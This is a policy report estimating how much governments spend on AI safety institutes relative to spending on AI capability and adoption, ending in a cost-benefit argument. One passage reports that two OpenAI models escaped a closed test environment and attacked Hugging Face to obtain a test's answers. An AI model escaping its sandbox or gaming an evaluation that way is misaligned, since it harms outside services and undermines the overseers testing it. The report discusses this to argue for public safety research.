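The network does not appear to have its own budget. Each member pays its own staff, and members fund shared projects case by case. At the launch, governments and private foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but the money came from their separate budgets. Adding such sums to the institutes' budgets would count some of the money twice. Canada's C$1 million for the alignment partnership likewise belongs only in the Canadian total, even though the UK institute helps run the research.

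Small members gain the most from this arrangement. Australia can use test methods it could never afford to develop on A$8 million a year and learn what larger institutes found. In return, it offers research on a narrower subject. But sharing saves money only if some member does the expensive work. Britain has by far the largest known budget of the testing institutes, and the US center no longer publishes its research. If the UK institute lost access to frontier models again, the others would have little to share about the newest ones.

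### Signatories without an institute

Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, ten have created or designated a national AI safety body: Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Australia, India and China. The other 18 appear to have none. Ten is a generous count, because it includes China's association and France's group of existing agencies.

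Five of the 18 (Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) are EU members, so the AI Office does part of the work for them. The other 13 have neither a national institute nor the AI Office: Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

None of these countries has broken the declaration, which left each country to decide what was appropriate. A cybersecurity agency or a university may also study AI risks without being called an institute. Rwanda and Ukraine have more urgent needs, and a team of six testers in Kigali would add little to what the UK institute already does. Cost is a much weaker excuse for Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which could afford the $5.5 million a year that Australia has made permanent.

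## How much public money goes to building and adopting AI?

Britain plans to spend roughly £2.9 billion ($3.9 billion) on building and adopting AI between April 2026 and March 2030, or about £730 million ($980 million) a year. In July 2026, US federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to a single program, the Genesis Mission. The White House did not say how many years that covers, and most of the money appears to come from budgets the agencies already had. South Korea's government planned to spend about ₩10 trillion ($7 billion) on AI in 2026.

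These totals are less reliable than the institutes' budgets. A safety institute is one body, often with its own budget line, but spending on AI research and adoption is spread over dozens of programs, and officials choose which ones to count as AI.

### Britain's £2 billion action plan

The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. In the Spending Review that June, the Treasury gave DSIT £2 billion to carry out the plan from 2026/27 to 2029/30, including £240 million for the UK institute. Civil Service World reports amounts for two other parts, and UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the country's largest public research funder) reports an amount for computing power.

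| Part of the plan | Amount | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing power for AI research | about £1,000m | $1,340m |
| Sovereign AI Unit | up to £500m | $670m |
| AI Security Institute | £240m | $322m |
| TechExpert, which funds PhD students | £48m | $64m |
| Remainder, with no published breakdown | about £212m | $284m |

The computing money is for the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers and young companies. DSIT wants to make it twenty times as powerful. The £1 billion is spread over five years and the £2 billion over four, so the first row may be slightly too high and the last slightly too low. The twentyfold increase is less generous than it sounds, because the resource started small and new chips do more work per pound than old ones.

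The Sovereign AI Unit works with the state-owned British Business Bank to support "the emergence of national AI champions". In November 2026 the two invested in Fractile, a firm in Bristol and London that designs AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Unlike a research grant, an investment may earn the government its money back, so the £500 million could end up costing taxpayers much less, or nothing. That figure is also a maximum, and the unit may spend less.

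Excluding the safety institute, the action plan comes to £1.76 billion, or £440 million a year. The Treasury allocated all of it in 2025, so later announcements about parts of the plan mostly refer to this money.

Most of the plan is capability spending. Britain pays for much of its AI adoption separately, from the £1.9 billion that the Spending Review set aside for digital projects across government, of which £1.2 billion was extra. This money pays for AI tools to make civil servants more productive, cut hospital waiting times and speed up planning decisions, but also for a government app, a digital wallet and the replacement of old computer systems. The government has not said how much of the £1.9 billion is for AI, so the British total here excludes all of it and is therefore too low, possibly by hundreds of millions of pounds.

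### The £1.6 billion from UKRI

UKRI plans to spend £1,584 million (about $2.1 billion) on AI over the same four years, its largest investment in any single area. The first column below covers research on government priorities, and the second covers help for innovative companies.

| Year | Research on government priorities | Support for companies | All targeted AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | £143m | £101m | £244m |
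| 2027/28 | £254m | £109m | £363m |
| 2028/29 | £340m | £115m | £455m |
| 2029/30 | £397m | £127m | £524m |

The yearly amounts add up to slightly more than £1,584 million because UKRI rounded them. UKRI's AI spending averages £396 million a year, but it more than doubles between the first year and the last. The safety institute's original allocation for those years was flat.

It is unclear how much of this is an increase on earlier years. Ministers call the sum a record, but UKRI has reorganized its whole budget around new categories and warns that the new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones.

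The £1,584 million also leaves out some AI work. UKRI has "significant additional AI investment" in other parts of its budget, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. It lists a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh separately, at £750 million over the four years. The AI total here excludes that service because climate scientists and physicists will be able to use the machine as well as AI researchers.

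The £1,584 million capability total may include some safety research. One of the six priorities in UKRI's AI strategy is "responsible and trustworthy AI", and the strategy also mentions explainable AI, which helps people understand why a system gave a particular answer. UKRI has not published an amount for either.

### Why the two British totals overlap

Adding the £2 billion to the £1.6 billion gives £3.6 billion, but that total overstates public spending on building and adopting AI because it includes money for the safety institute and probably counts several projects twice.

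UKRI states that its AI line includes work it will do on behalf of DSIT, the department that received the £2 billion. When UKRI published its AI strategy in February 2026, it named three investments that the government had already announced and that UKRI would now deliver:

- up to £250 million for cloud computing in the AI Research Resource, announced in July 2025
- up to £137 million for using AI in science, starting with drug discovery, announced in November 2025
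- £36 million to upgrade Dawn, a supercomputer at the University of Cambridge, announced in January 2026

The first item is almost certainly in both totals, because expanding the AI Research Resource is a central part of the action plan. The Dawn upgrade probably is too. It is less certain that both include the science money, since DSIT announced it as part of a separate strategy. If all three are in both totals, the overlap is £423 million.

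| Step | Four-year total | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunities Action Plan | £2,000m | £500m |
| Subtract the safety institute | −£240m | −£60m |
| Add UKRI's targeted AI spending | +£1,584m | +£396m |
| Subtract the three projects | −£423m | −£106m |
| Capability and adoption spending | £2,921m | £730m |

The total would be £3,344 million if the action plan paid for none of UKRI's AI line, and £1,760 million if it paid for all of it. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure could be some way below £2,921 million, because UKRI has not published a full list of the work it does for DSIT and says the amounts may change.

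These figures exclude the October 2026 package, which provides about £183 million more for companies, research, local partnerships and training. The Treasury did not say over what period the money would be spent.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order told the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, which would train AI models for science and run robotic laboratories, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The official goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. Under this report's definitions, the mission is mostly adoption spending because its main purpose is to get scientists to use AI, but the platform and the new scientific models are capability spending.

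The Genesis Mission had no defined budget when it began. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in commitments to it from over 15 federal agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the commitments as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. It does not state the period they cover or break the total down by agency.

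That description makes the $5 billion hard to interpret. A research award is money, but NASA can share a valuable dataset it has collected over decades without spending the dataset's value again. UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), a briefing from a network of universities and companies, puts "commitments" in quotation marks and describes the funding opportunities as future ones.

Individual agencies were more specific. The figures below come from *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) and the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (AIP, 2026).

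| Agency | Amount | What it pays for | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | over $200m | AI for defense science | fiscal 2026 |
| Defense | over $1,300m | the same | fiscal 2027 |
| National Science Foundation | $380m | 20 automated laboratories | not stated |
| National Science Foundation | up to $100m | datasets that AI systems can use | not stated |
| National Science Foundation | over $80m | data infrastructure | not stated |
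| Energy | over $250m | 278 research projects | up to three years for the largest |
| NASA | over $100m | AI for space science and engineering | "the next few years" |

These amounts come to about $2.4 billion, a little less than half the total Kratsios announced. Some of the rest probably comes from the health and veterans' departments, which are contributing medical records and results from long-running health studies. The White House has not said what value, if any, it put on these contributions.

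The yearly figure depends heavily on the spending period, which is not stated. If agencies spend the $5 billion over fiscal 2026 and 2027, as the Pentagon plans to do with its share, the average is $2.5 billion a year. Over five years, it would be $1 billion a year. The real average is probably between the two, because the named programs include both short and long commitments.

### How much of the $5 billion is new?

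Very little of the $5 billion that the U.S. has pledged for AI in government-backed research is demonstrably new. Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). At the same hearing, he said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The administration is therefore moving money toward AI within a research budget it wants to shrink.

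Redirecting money to AI from other fields reflects the administration's priorities as much as new spending would. But adding the $5 billion to what agencies already spend on AI would count much of it twice.

More than half of the $2.4 billion with a named purpose was the Pentagon's plan for fiscal 2027, and Congress had not appropriated money for it when the Pentagon announced it. Congress may not fund such plans in full. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. The Senate's draft caps funding for Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $468 million, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Until 11 December, the department is operating at fiscal 2026 funding levels under the same kind of temporary law that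 limits the US center.

Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding" and would take a decade. Limits on the funding Congress approves therefore affect AI programs as well as AI safety, although the amounts are very different.

A 2025 law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and gave its nuclear security agency $115 million to use AI in national security work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). In October, the department awarded $159 million to 12 projects that had reached a second phase, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The projects include a computer model of a fusion device and AI systems that design enzymes.

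### Other American research and defense money

The National Science Foundation has paid for AI research at American universities for decades. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $655 million for the foundation's AI work, less than the foundation planned to spend on it in 2025. The administration also wants to cut the foundation's total budget by 55 percent, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, so AI would make up about a sixth of the remaining budget. The foundation expects it could then fund only 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent.

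The request for the Energy Department was more than Congress seems willing to approve. The request for the National Science Foundation is probably less than the agency will get, since the Senate's bills keep funding for most civilian research close to its 2026 level. Adding the $655 million to the foundation's $560 million for Genesis would probably count some grants twice.

Defense is the largest category of American public spending on AI and the hardest to measure. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, but most of that was for drones and other vehicles, and only about $1.2 billion was for software. Counting the full request would therefore overstate spending on AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though the companies receive the full amount only if the Pentagon orders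 enough work.

The Pentagon's $1.5 billion for Genesis has a clearer connection to AI, though not all of it makes AI more powerful. Its main project is the Digital Biosecurity Forge, which the Pentagon is building with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Other Genesis projects will use AI to detect biological threats or trace nuclear material to its source. These projects are as hard to classify as Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. The Pentagon has not published how much each project costs, so the full amount stays in the adoption total.

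### The EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India

The table gives one main program for each government, excludes safety institutes where the figures allow it, and uses rounded exchange rates. The five rows measure different things, so they are more useful for seeing the scale of each program than for ranking the governments.

| Government | What the figure covers | Period | Yearly amount | In US dollars |
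|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI in its research and digital programs | each year to 2027 | about €1bn | $1.2bn |
| Canada | 2024 budget package | average over five years | C$470m | $340m |
| Japan | economy ministry's money for domestic AI models, data and robotics | fiscal 2026 | about ¥390bn | $2.5bn |
| South Korea | all government AI programs | 2026 | about ₩10tn | $7bn |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | average over five years | ₹20.7bn | $230m |

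The European Commission invests about €1 billion a year in AI through Horizon Europe, its research program, and Digital Europe, which helps companies and public bodies adopt new technology. In October 2025 the Commission announced €1 billion for its Apply AI strategy, which promotes the use of AI in industries such as health and manufacturing. That money comes from existing programs, including the same two, so it should be counted as part of the yearly figure. The yearly figure does not include national programs in France, Germany and elsewhere.

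Canada's C$2.4 billion package includes C$2 billion over five years for computing power. The table leaves out the package's C$50 million for the safety institute. In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government promised C$926 million for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that came from money it had already set aside, so only about C$126 million was new.

Japan announced a much larger plan in November 2024, with more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) in public support up to fiscal 2030. The plan covers both AI and semiconductors, and chip factories take a large share. It also includes loan guarantees, which cost nothing unless a borrower defaults. The narrower figure in the table, ¥390 billion, is a better guide to what Japan spends on AI itself.

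South Korea's government tripled its AI budget between 2025, when it was ₩3.3 trillion, and 2026. Its budget proposal set aside about a quarter of the money for spreading AI through industry, daily life and public services, and the rest for training people and building infrastructure, including thousands of advanced chips. South Korea counts AI projects across all its ministries, while Britain and the United States do not, so its lead over them is partly due to more complete accounting.

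India's cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The largest part is for computing power, which the government rents to startups and researchers at a subsidized price. Actual spending so far has been well below the planned yearly average. The government budgeted ₹20 billion for 2025/26 and later reduced its estimate to ₹8 billion.

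### Company money that governments announce

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced science initiatives worth more than $6 billion, a total that combines commitments from federal agencies, companies, universities and charities. Eleven companies supplied $2.4 billion of it in AI tools and computing credits for the Genesis Mission (Edwards, 2026, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each.

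This in-kind support comes from companies, so none of it counts as public spending. Nvidia's pledge runs for five years, so it averages $200 million a year. A credit is worth its face value only to someone who would otherwise have paid that price, and providing it costs the company less. The companies also gain future customers among the scientists who learn to use their products.

The other $3.6 billion also includes money from outside the federal government. Universities, companies and the state of Georgia are jointly funding a $1 billion computing project, and industry and charities are providing more than $310 million for scientific equipment. The federal share cannot be calculated from Edwards's figures, so the American total here includes only the July commitments. The credits may still be useful to researchers, and Gil said partnerships are important because public funding is limited.

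### Why governments say they spend it

Governments most often cite economic growth as their reason for spending public money on AI. When Britain moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, it also created an AI Taskforce, which the Cabinet Office said was meant to unlock "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". UKRI aims to attract at least three pounds of private money for each pound it invests in its priority programs. Even if it meets this target, some of those companies would have invested anyway. Governments have published far more figures on planned AI spending than on the results of earlier spending.

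Ministers can point to more concrete results in public services. UKRI has supported a system that finds faults in overhead railway lines before they cause delays. It also backed a tool that identifies more than 150 structures in brain scans. Doctors and researchers have used the tool in over 10,000 patient visits and more than 40 clinical trials. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, cited earlier cancer detection and shorter waiting lists when he led the British delegation to the New Delhi summit. American officials make similar promises about childhood cancer and chronic disease. Such projects are popular, and their benefits are easier to explain to voters than those of a successful safety test, where the best outcome is that no harm occurs.

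For security, governments want AI both to protect them from attackers, for example by detecting biological threats, and to strengthen their own armed forces. One goal of the Genesis Mission is to shorten the time needed to design, test and certify parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. The Bletchley signatories were worried about misuse by others and did not mention governments using AI in this way.

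American officials usually connect security with leadership. Kratsios wants to use AI for discovery "at a scale no one else on the planet can match", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, says Trump has ordered the United States to be the dominant power in AI. A government that believes a rival will build powerful AI anyway would expect to lose its advantage by spending less, without removing the danger. This argument is weaker for the parts of Genesis that deal with crops, bridges and the electricity grid, because few people would describe that work as a race.

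Smaller countries worry more about depending on foreign suppliers. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, Canada's public computing program and South Korea's support for domestic models are partly meant to reduce that dependence. The UK institute's temporary loss of access to new American models in September 2026 made the concern more plausible. A hospital or power company that relied on the same models could temporarily lose access too.

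These programs may not give countries independence from foreign suppliers. The largest American technology companies each invest more in an ordinary week than the Sovereign AI Unit can invest in four years. Most public AI supercomputers also run on chips designed by American firms, so a country that builds one depends less on foreign cloud providers but still needs foreign hardware. Britain has invested in Fractile to try to reduce that dependence, but the young chip designer will take years to replace an established supplier, if it ever does.

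A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. A country with its own computers and specialists can run important services during a dispute, bargain for better terms and check foreign companies' claims about their products. The ability to check those claims is also useful for safety, because a government needs many of the same people and machines to test frontier models.

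## How large is the gap when both sides are counted alike?

Between 2026 and 2030, Britain plans to spend about 12 percent as much on its AI Security Institute as on building and adopting AI. The American figure is about 0.3 percent. These are *safety shares*, a safety institute's budget divided by what the same government spends on AI capabilities and adoption over the same years. Depending on what counts as safety and what counts as AI, Britain's share could reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 27 percent, and the American share from 0.06 to 9 percent.

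### Britain, step by step

The simplest calculation divides the institute's £240 million by the £2 billion for the AI action plan, which gives 12 percent. Both figures come from the June 2025 Spending Review, as reported by Civil Service World. But the £2 billion includes the institute's own £240 million and leaves out most of what UKRI, the public research funder, spends on AI.

| Step | Institute | Building and adopting AI | Safety share |
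|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 plan, with the institute on both sides | £240m | £2,000m | 12.0% |
| Remove the institute from the other side | £240m | £1,760m | 13.6% |
| Add UKRI's AI spending, less the likely overlap | £240m | £2,921m | 8.2% |
| Add the October 2026 package to both sides | £360m | £3,104m | 11.6% |

The last figure is so close to the first by coincidence. The October package raised the institute's budget by half but added only about 6 percent to the other side. The four-year share is the same whether the institute spends its extra £120 million over two years or four, as long as it spends it all by March 2030.

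The main uncertainty is how much the action plan and UKRI's budget overlap. The share is 10 percent if they do not overlap and 19 percent if the action plan pays for all of UKRI's AI work.

An average also doesn't show that the share is falling. If all the money except UKRI's is spread evenly across the years, the share falls from about 14 percent in 2026/27 to 10 percent in 2029/30, because UKRI's AI budget more than doubles while the institute's stays flat.

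Data on government contracts give a rough check. Britain committed $454.4 million to AI contracts in 2024, according to *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. If the institute and its predecessor spent about £50 million ($67 million) that year, their spending equaled about 15 percent of the contract total. The contract data leave out some public spending, so their true share was probably lower.

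### The United States, Canada and India

The United States has no single plan that covers both safety and other AI spending. Granted AI, a company that sells software for writing grant applications, puts federal non-defense AI research at $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. The US center's budget of at most $10 million in fiscal 2026 is about 0.3 percent of that. The two figures are a year apart, and the $3.3 billion is only approximate because Granted AI's examples of non-defense research include work by a defense agency.

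Other totals give similar results. Measured against the Genesis Mission's $5 billion, the share is 0.4 percent if agencies spend the money over two years and 1 percent if they spend it over five, though Genesis is only one program. The AI Index counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, or $1.7 billion a year, which puts the share at 0.6 percent. That share is too high because spending rose sharply after 2020. If Congress approved the president's full request of $27 million for the center, the share would be about 0.8 percent of the $3.3 billion.

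IFP, a Washington think tank, also counts a $10 million loan to the center from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies improve their technology. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the center had about $15 million in 2026, or 0.45 percent of the $3.3 billion. The stopgap law holds the center at its 2026 appropriation, so without another loan it would have a third less money than in 2026.

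Canada's figures are easier to compare because the 2024 budget funded its institute as part of a larger AI package. The institute's C$50 million is 2.1 percent of the C$2.35 billion for the rest of the package. India originally planned to spend ₹205 million, or 0.2 percent of its ₹103.7 billion AI mission, on "safe and trusted" AI.

Australia's share looks large because the comparison counts only part of its AI spending. Its safety institute's A$29.9 million is 13 percent of the A$225 million for AI in the public service, which would put it slightly ahead of Britain, but the A$225 million covers only one adoption program and leaves out research and computing. Germany committed $206.6 million to AI contracts in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, but its share is zero because it has no safety institute and the comparison excludes any safety research at its universities.

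### Safety research outside the institutes

Britain's largest public AI safety program outside the institute is probably Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its funding is £59 million (about $79 million). Researchers write a mathematical model of the system an AI will control, such as a power grid, and a precise statement of what "safe" means for it. The AI then has to prove that its actions will stay within those limits, in a form a computer can check.

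The program's purpose has changed. An earlier description, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, promised safety standards for "transformational AI" and warned that current techniques could not be relied on. ARIA's *Funded projects* now describes the aim as using fleets of AI agents to verify critical computer and physical systems, and new funding is open for cybersecurity. In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, ARIA also hopes that companies will be able to adopt AI for supply chains and clinical trials. Both descriptions give a budget of £59 million, so a budget table would not show that some of the money had moved from safety to adoption.

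ARIA does not say how many years the £59 million covers. Spread over four years, it would come to about £15 million a year. Even if all of it were spent between 2026 and 2030, it would raise Britain's share by only 2 percentage points, to 13.5 percent.

A second ARIA program, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million (about $67 million) for research on secure dealings between AI agents that negotiate or make payments on people's behalf. Its projects last 3 to 18 months and can receive up to £3 million each (Almeida, 2026, *UK's ARIA Opens £50M Fund for Trustworthy AI Agent Research*). The work could help contain a rogue agent, but it would also make agents more useful for business.

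The UK institute's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study how to keep AI systems under human control. It started with about £15 million (about $20 million) in July 2025 and grew to about £27 million (about $36 million) by February 2026. Adding this fund to the institute's budget would count some money twice, because the institute's contribution comes from that budget. Other contributions come from charities, other governments and AI companies.

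American research money is harder to identify because the National Science Foundation (NSF) does not separate safety from the rest of its AI research. Its clearest current program is AI Forge, which it developed with the US center and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. University teams will study how models reach their answers, how to control them and how to protect them from attack. All three subjects matter for catastrophic risk, but NSF's *AI Forge* also says the research can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies.

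AI Forge has no published total. DARPA said in a request for information that it expected to make several awards, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. Three small awards would cost about $2 million a year and ten large ones $30 million. The program is new, and the website of its research forum, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

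ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* recommends that Congress build on AI Forge. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. ARI argues that competing companies will not pay for enough research into preventing such failures, and that charities are too small to fill the gap. This is a good reason for more public research, but it does not show how much more is needed, and ARI gives no total for what the government already spends.

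### Biosecurity and cyber defense

Counting biosecurity and cyber defense changes Britain's result much more than counting safety research does. The October package has £359 million (about $481 million) for these purposes, including the £40 million unit for rogue AI agents. The £359 million almost equals the institute's four-year budget, so counting it doubles the safety share to 23 percent.

EconoTimes counted two-thirds of the package announced on 24 October as "security", but only 19 percent was for the institute. A reader who takes "security" to mean testing dangerous models will think Britain spends more than three times as much on that testing as it does.

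Some cyber programs have too little to do with AI to count at all. DSIT describes a £210 million Government Cyber Action Plan, and the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) announced another £90 million for cyber security. Britain would need much of this protection even if AI had never become good at hacking.

A generous estimate of US spending on protection could include all of the Pentagon's $200 million for the Genesis Mission in fiscal 2026, because some of that money is for biosecurity.

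### Defense AI and general computing

Counting more spending on the other side makes the safety share smaller. Britain is spending up to £750 million (about $1.0 billion) on a supercomputer in Edinburgh, which Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* lists separately from the £2 billion for the action plan. The government also has £1.9 billion for digital projects, only some of which use AI. In 2025 it promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that uses AI and other software to connect military sensors and weapons. Adding all three brings the other side to £6.75 billion (about $9.1 billion) and cuts the safety share to 5 percent.

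The UK government's review of the first year of its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes a £2 billion commitment to expand computing power alone. This is probably a different £2 billion from the one in the Spending Review, but adding it to the wider British total would count most of it twice. The AI Research Resource and the Edinburgh supercomputer account for about £1.75 billion of it, and both are already in that total.

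The U.S. share depends most on how much defense spending is counted. Adding the Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for autonomous systems to the $3.3 billion lowers the share to 0.06 percent. Adding only the $1.2 billion of that request for software makes it 0.2 percent. Counting the Energy Department's scientific computing office, which has a budget of about $1 billion a year, makes little difference.

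### Low, middle and high estimates

The low estimates compare the institute alone with the widest total for other AI spending. The middle estimates compare the institute with the main capability and adoption programs. The high estimates add safety research, biosecurity and cyber defense to the safety side where figures exist.

| Country | Period | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 5% | 12% | 27% |
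| United States | fiscal 2026 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Canada | five years from the 2024 budget | 1.9% | 2.1% | 4% |
| India | five-year plan of 2024 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The high American estimate is very generous because it counts all of NIST's $56 million for AI, the half of the loan that falls in the year, $30 million for AI Forge and the Pentagon's full $200 million. The Pentagon's money makes up more than two-thirds of that total, and without it the share is under 3 percent.

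The high estimate for Canada assumes its safety institute gets a quarter of the C$200 million the government promised to four AI bodies in June 2026. The low estimate assumes it gets none of that money and adds the new money in the November 2025 budget to the other side. The high estimate for India assumes safety projects received their full planned funding while the rest of the mission spent only ₹8 billion a year. Neither country has a good figure for defense AI spending, so the low estimates for both are probably too high.

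Under every method, all four governments spend more on building and adopting AI than on making it safe. Even if Britain's safety total also included the £300 million for general cyber security and £200 million in free credits from AI companies, and the action plan already paid for all of UKRI's AI work, the safety total would still be only about two-thirds of the total for building and adoption.

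Britain's lead over the United States also holds when the same rules apply to both countries. It is about 40 to 1 in the middle estimates and 3 to 1 in the high ones. But the high American estimate is above the low British one, so counting differently for each country, such as including biosecurity for one and drones for the other, can reverse the order.

The order of the other countries is less certain. Canada's share is well above the US share in the low and middle estimates. But it is below the US share in the high estimates, entirely because of the Pentagon's money. The difference between the United States and India in the middle estimates is too small to be meaningful.

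The institute's budget can fairly be described as about a tenth of the budget for Britain's main AI programs, but the accounts don't support a figure as precise as 12 percent.

### Free models and computing credits

In-kind support from AI companies can make the safety side look larger. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the AI Biosecurity Lab credits worth up to £200 million. Counting those credits would raise Britain's high estimate from 27 to 33 percent without any increase in public spending.

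A fair comparison would also count company support for adoption. If companies provided their promised $2.4 billion for the Genesis Mission over five years, they would add $480 million a year to American adoption spending, which is 48 times the US center's appropriation.

The promised credits are worth up to £200 million, twice the £100 million that the government is putting into the biosecurity lab. The conflict of interest is indirect because the UK institute, not the lab, tests the donors' models. But a government that relies on two companies for its defenses against disease has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with either. There is no evidence that the credits have influenced a test so far.

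Companies can also benefit from this kind of arrangement. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, proposed that American AI companies give government-funded researchers model access and credits. In return, publicly paid researchers would work on the companies' practical problems, and the companies would get early use of the results and a share in the intellectual property. This would be a reasonable way to make products more reliable, but a poor way to find out whether a product should be released at all, because the company could decline to share the model that most needed checking.

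AI Forge already gives companies some influence over what the government studies. Eight frontier developers took part in the workshop that defined its research challenges, along with more than 15 chief AI officers from defense, intelligence and other government bodies. The developers know more than anyone about how their models fail, so the workshop needed them. But they may be less keen to suggest research that could show their products are unsafe.

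Governments could end their dependence on computing credits fairly cheaply. In IFP's cost model for a larger US center, computing costs only 8 percent as much as staff and overheads. If that is roughly right, a testing institute could pay for its own computing and still spend most of its money on people.

Access to models is a harder problem because a bigger budget does not secure it. IFP reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American power grids and hospitals, still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it, despite having a far larger budget than the US center.

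### Published estimates of the total

Published estimates of public AI safety spending often mix annual and multi-year figures. The EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* lists $10 million for the US center, $100 million for the UK institute, $50 million for Canada's and more than €100 million for implementing the EU's AI Act. The American figure covers one year. Canada's covers five years and is in Canadian dollars, so it comes to about US$7 million a year. The British figure seems to be the £100 million that the government first gave its taskforce, mislabeled as dollars. The European figure is for enforcing the Act, most of which does not concern frontier models.

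The same page cites a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between spending on AI capabilities and on safety, which it attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The ratio compares more than $100 billion from companies with about $10 million of public safety research, but $10 million is roughly the US center's budget alone. The ratio is closer to 900 to 1 when the known budgets of other governments' institutes are included. Both ratios compare private spending on capabilities with public spending on safety and leave out what companies spend on safety.

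Sysart, a technology blog, makes a similar mistake in the opposite direction. It compares $20.4 billion of American public investment in AI with $285.9 billion of private investment and concludes that the first is about 7 percent of the second. But the public figure covers 12 years, while the private figure covers only 2025. Average yearly public investment is about 0.6 percent of the 2025 private figure.

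IFP's estimate for the United States also looks too high. IFP says the country would spend $850 million a year on its center if it matched the British institute's share of total government spending. Britain's public spending is about £1.35 trillion a year, so the institute's £66 million in 2025/26 was about £49 of every £1 million. The same share of roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending is about $340 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending. Matching the institute's share of British national income would take about $680 million. Even $340 million is 34 times what Congress let the center spend in 2026.

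Adding up the separate budgets gives a better but incomplete total. The budgets of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, Singapore and India, plus the EU's testing contract, come to about $115 million a year. If Britain spreads its October money over four years, the total rises to about $155 million. Both totals leave out the EU AI Office's own employees and the staff that Japan, South Korea, France and China borrow from other agencies. Britain provides about 70 percent of the lower total and more than 75 percent of the higher one.

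## How much spending would match the declared risk?

Proposed standards for U.S. spending range from nothing to more than $300 billion a year, while the country's testing center may spend $10 million. The largest figures come from an economic model that seems to undercount costs. More defensible calculations mostly give between $100 million and a few billion dollars a year. Britain's institute is much closer to these standards but would need about three times its budget to reach the share that leading AI researchers called for in 2023.

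### The price of a small chance

Governments already put a price on small risks of death when they decide whether a road barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost. The usual measure is the *value of a statistical life*. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The transportation department's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

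Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. For the 340 million people in the United States, that means 340,000 expected deaths. At $10 million each, the expected loss is $3.4 trillion.

Spending $10 million a year for those ten years costs $100 million, the value of ten statistical lives. Ten is about 0.003 percent of 340,000. The money therefore pays for itself if it removes 0.003 percent of the risk, lowering the chance from 0.1 percent to 0.099997 percent. (This ignores discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later benefits, which could double the threshold.)

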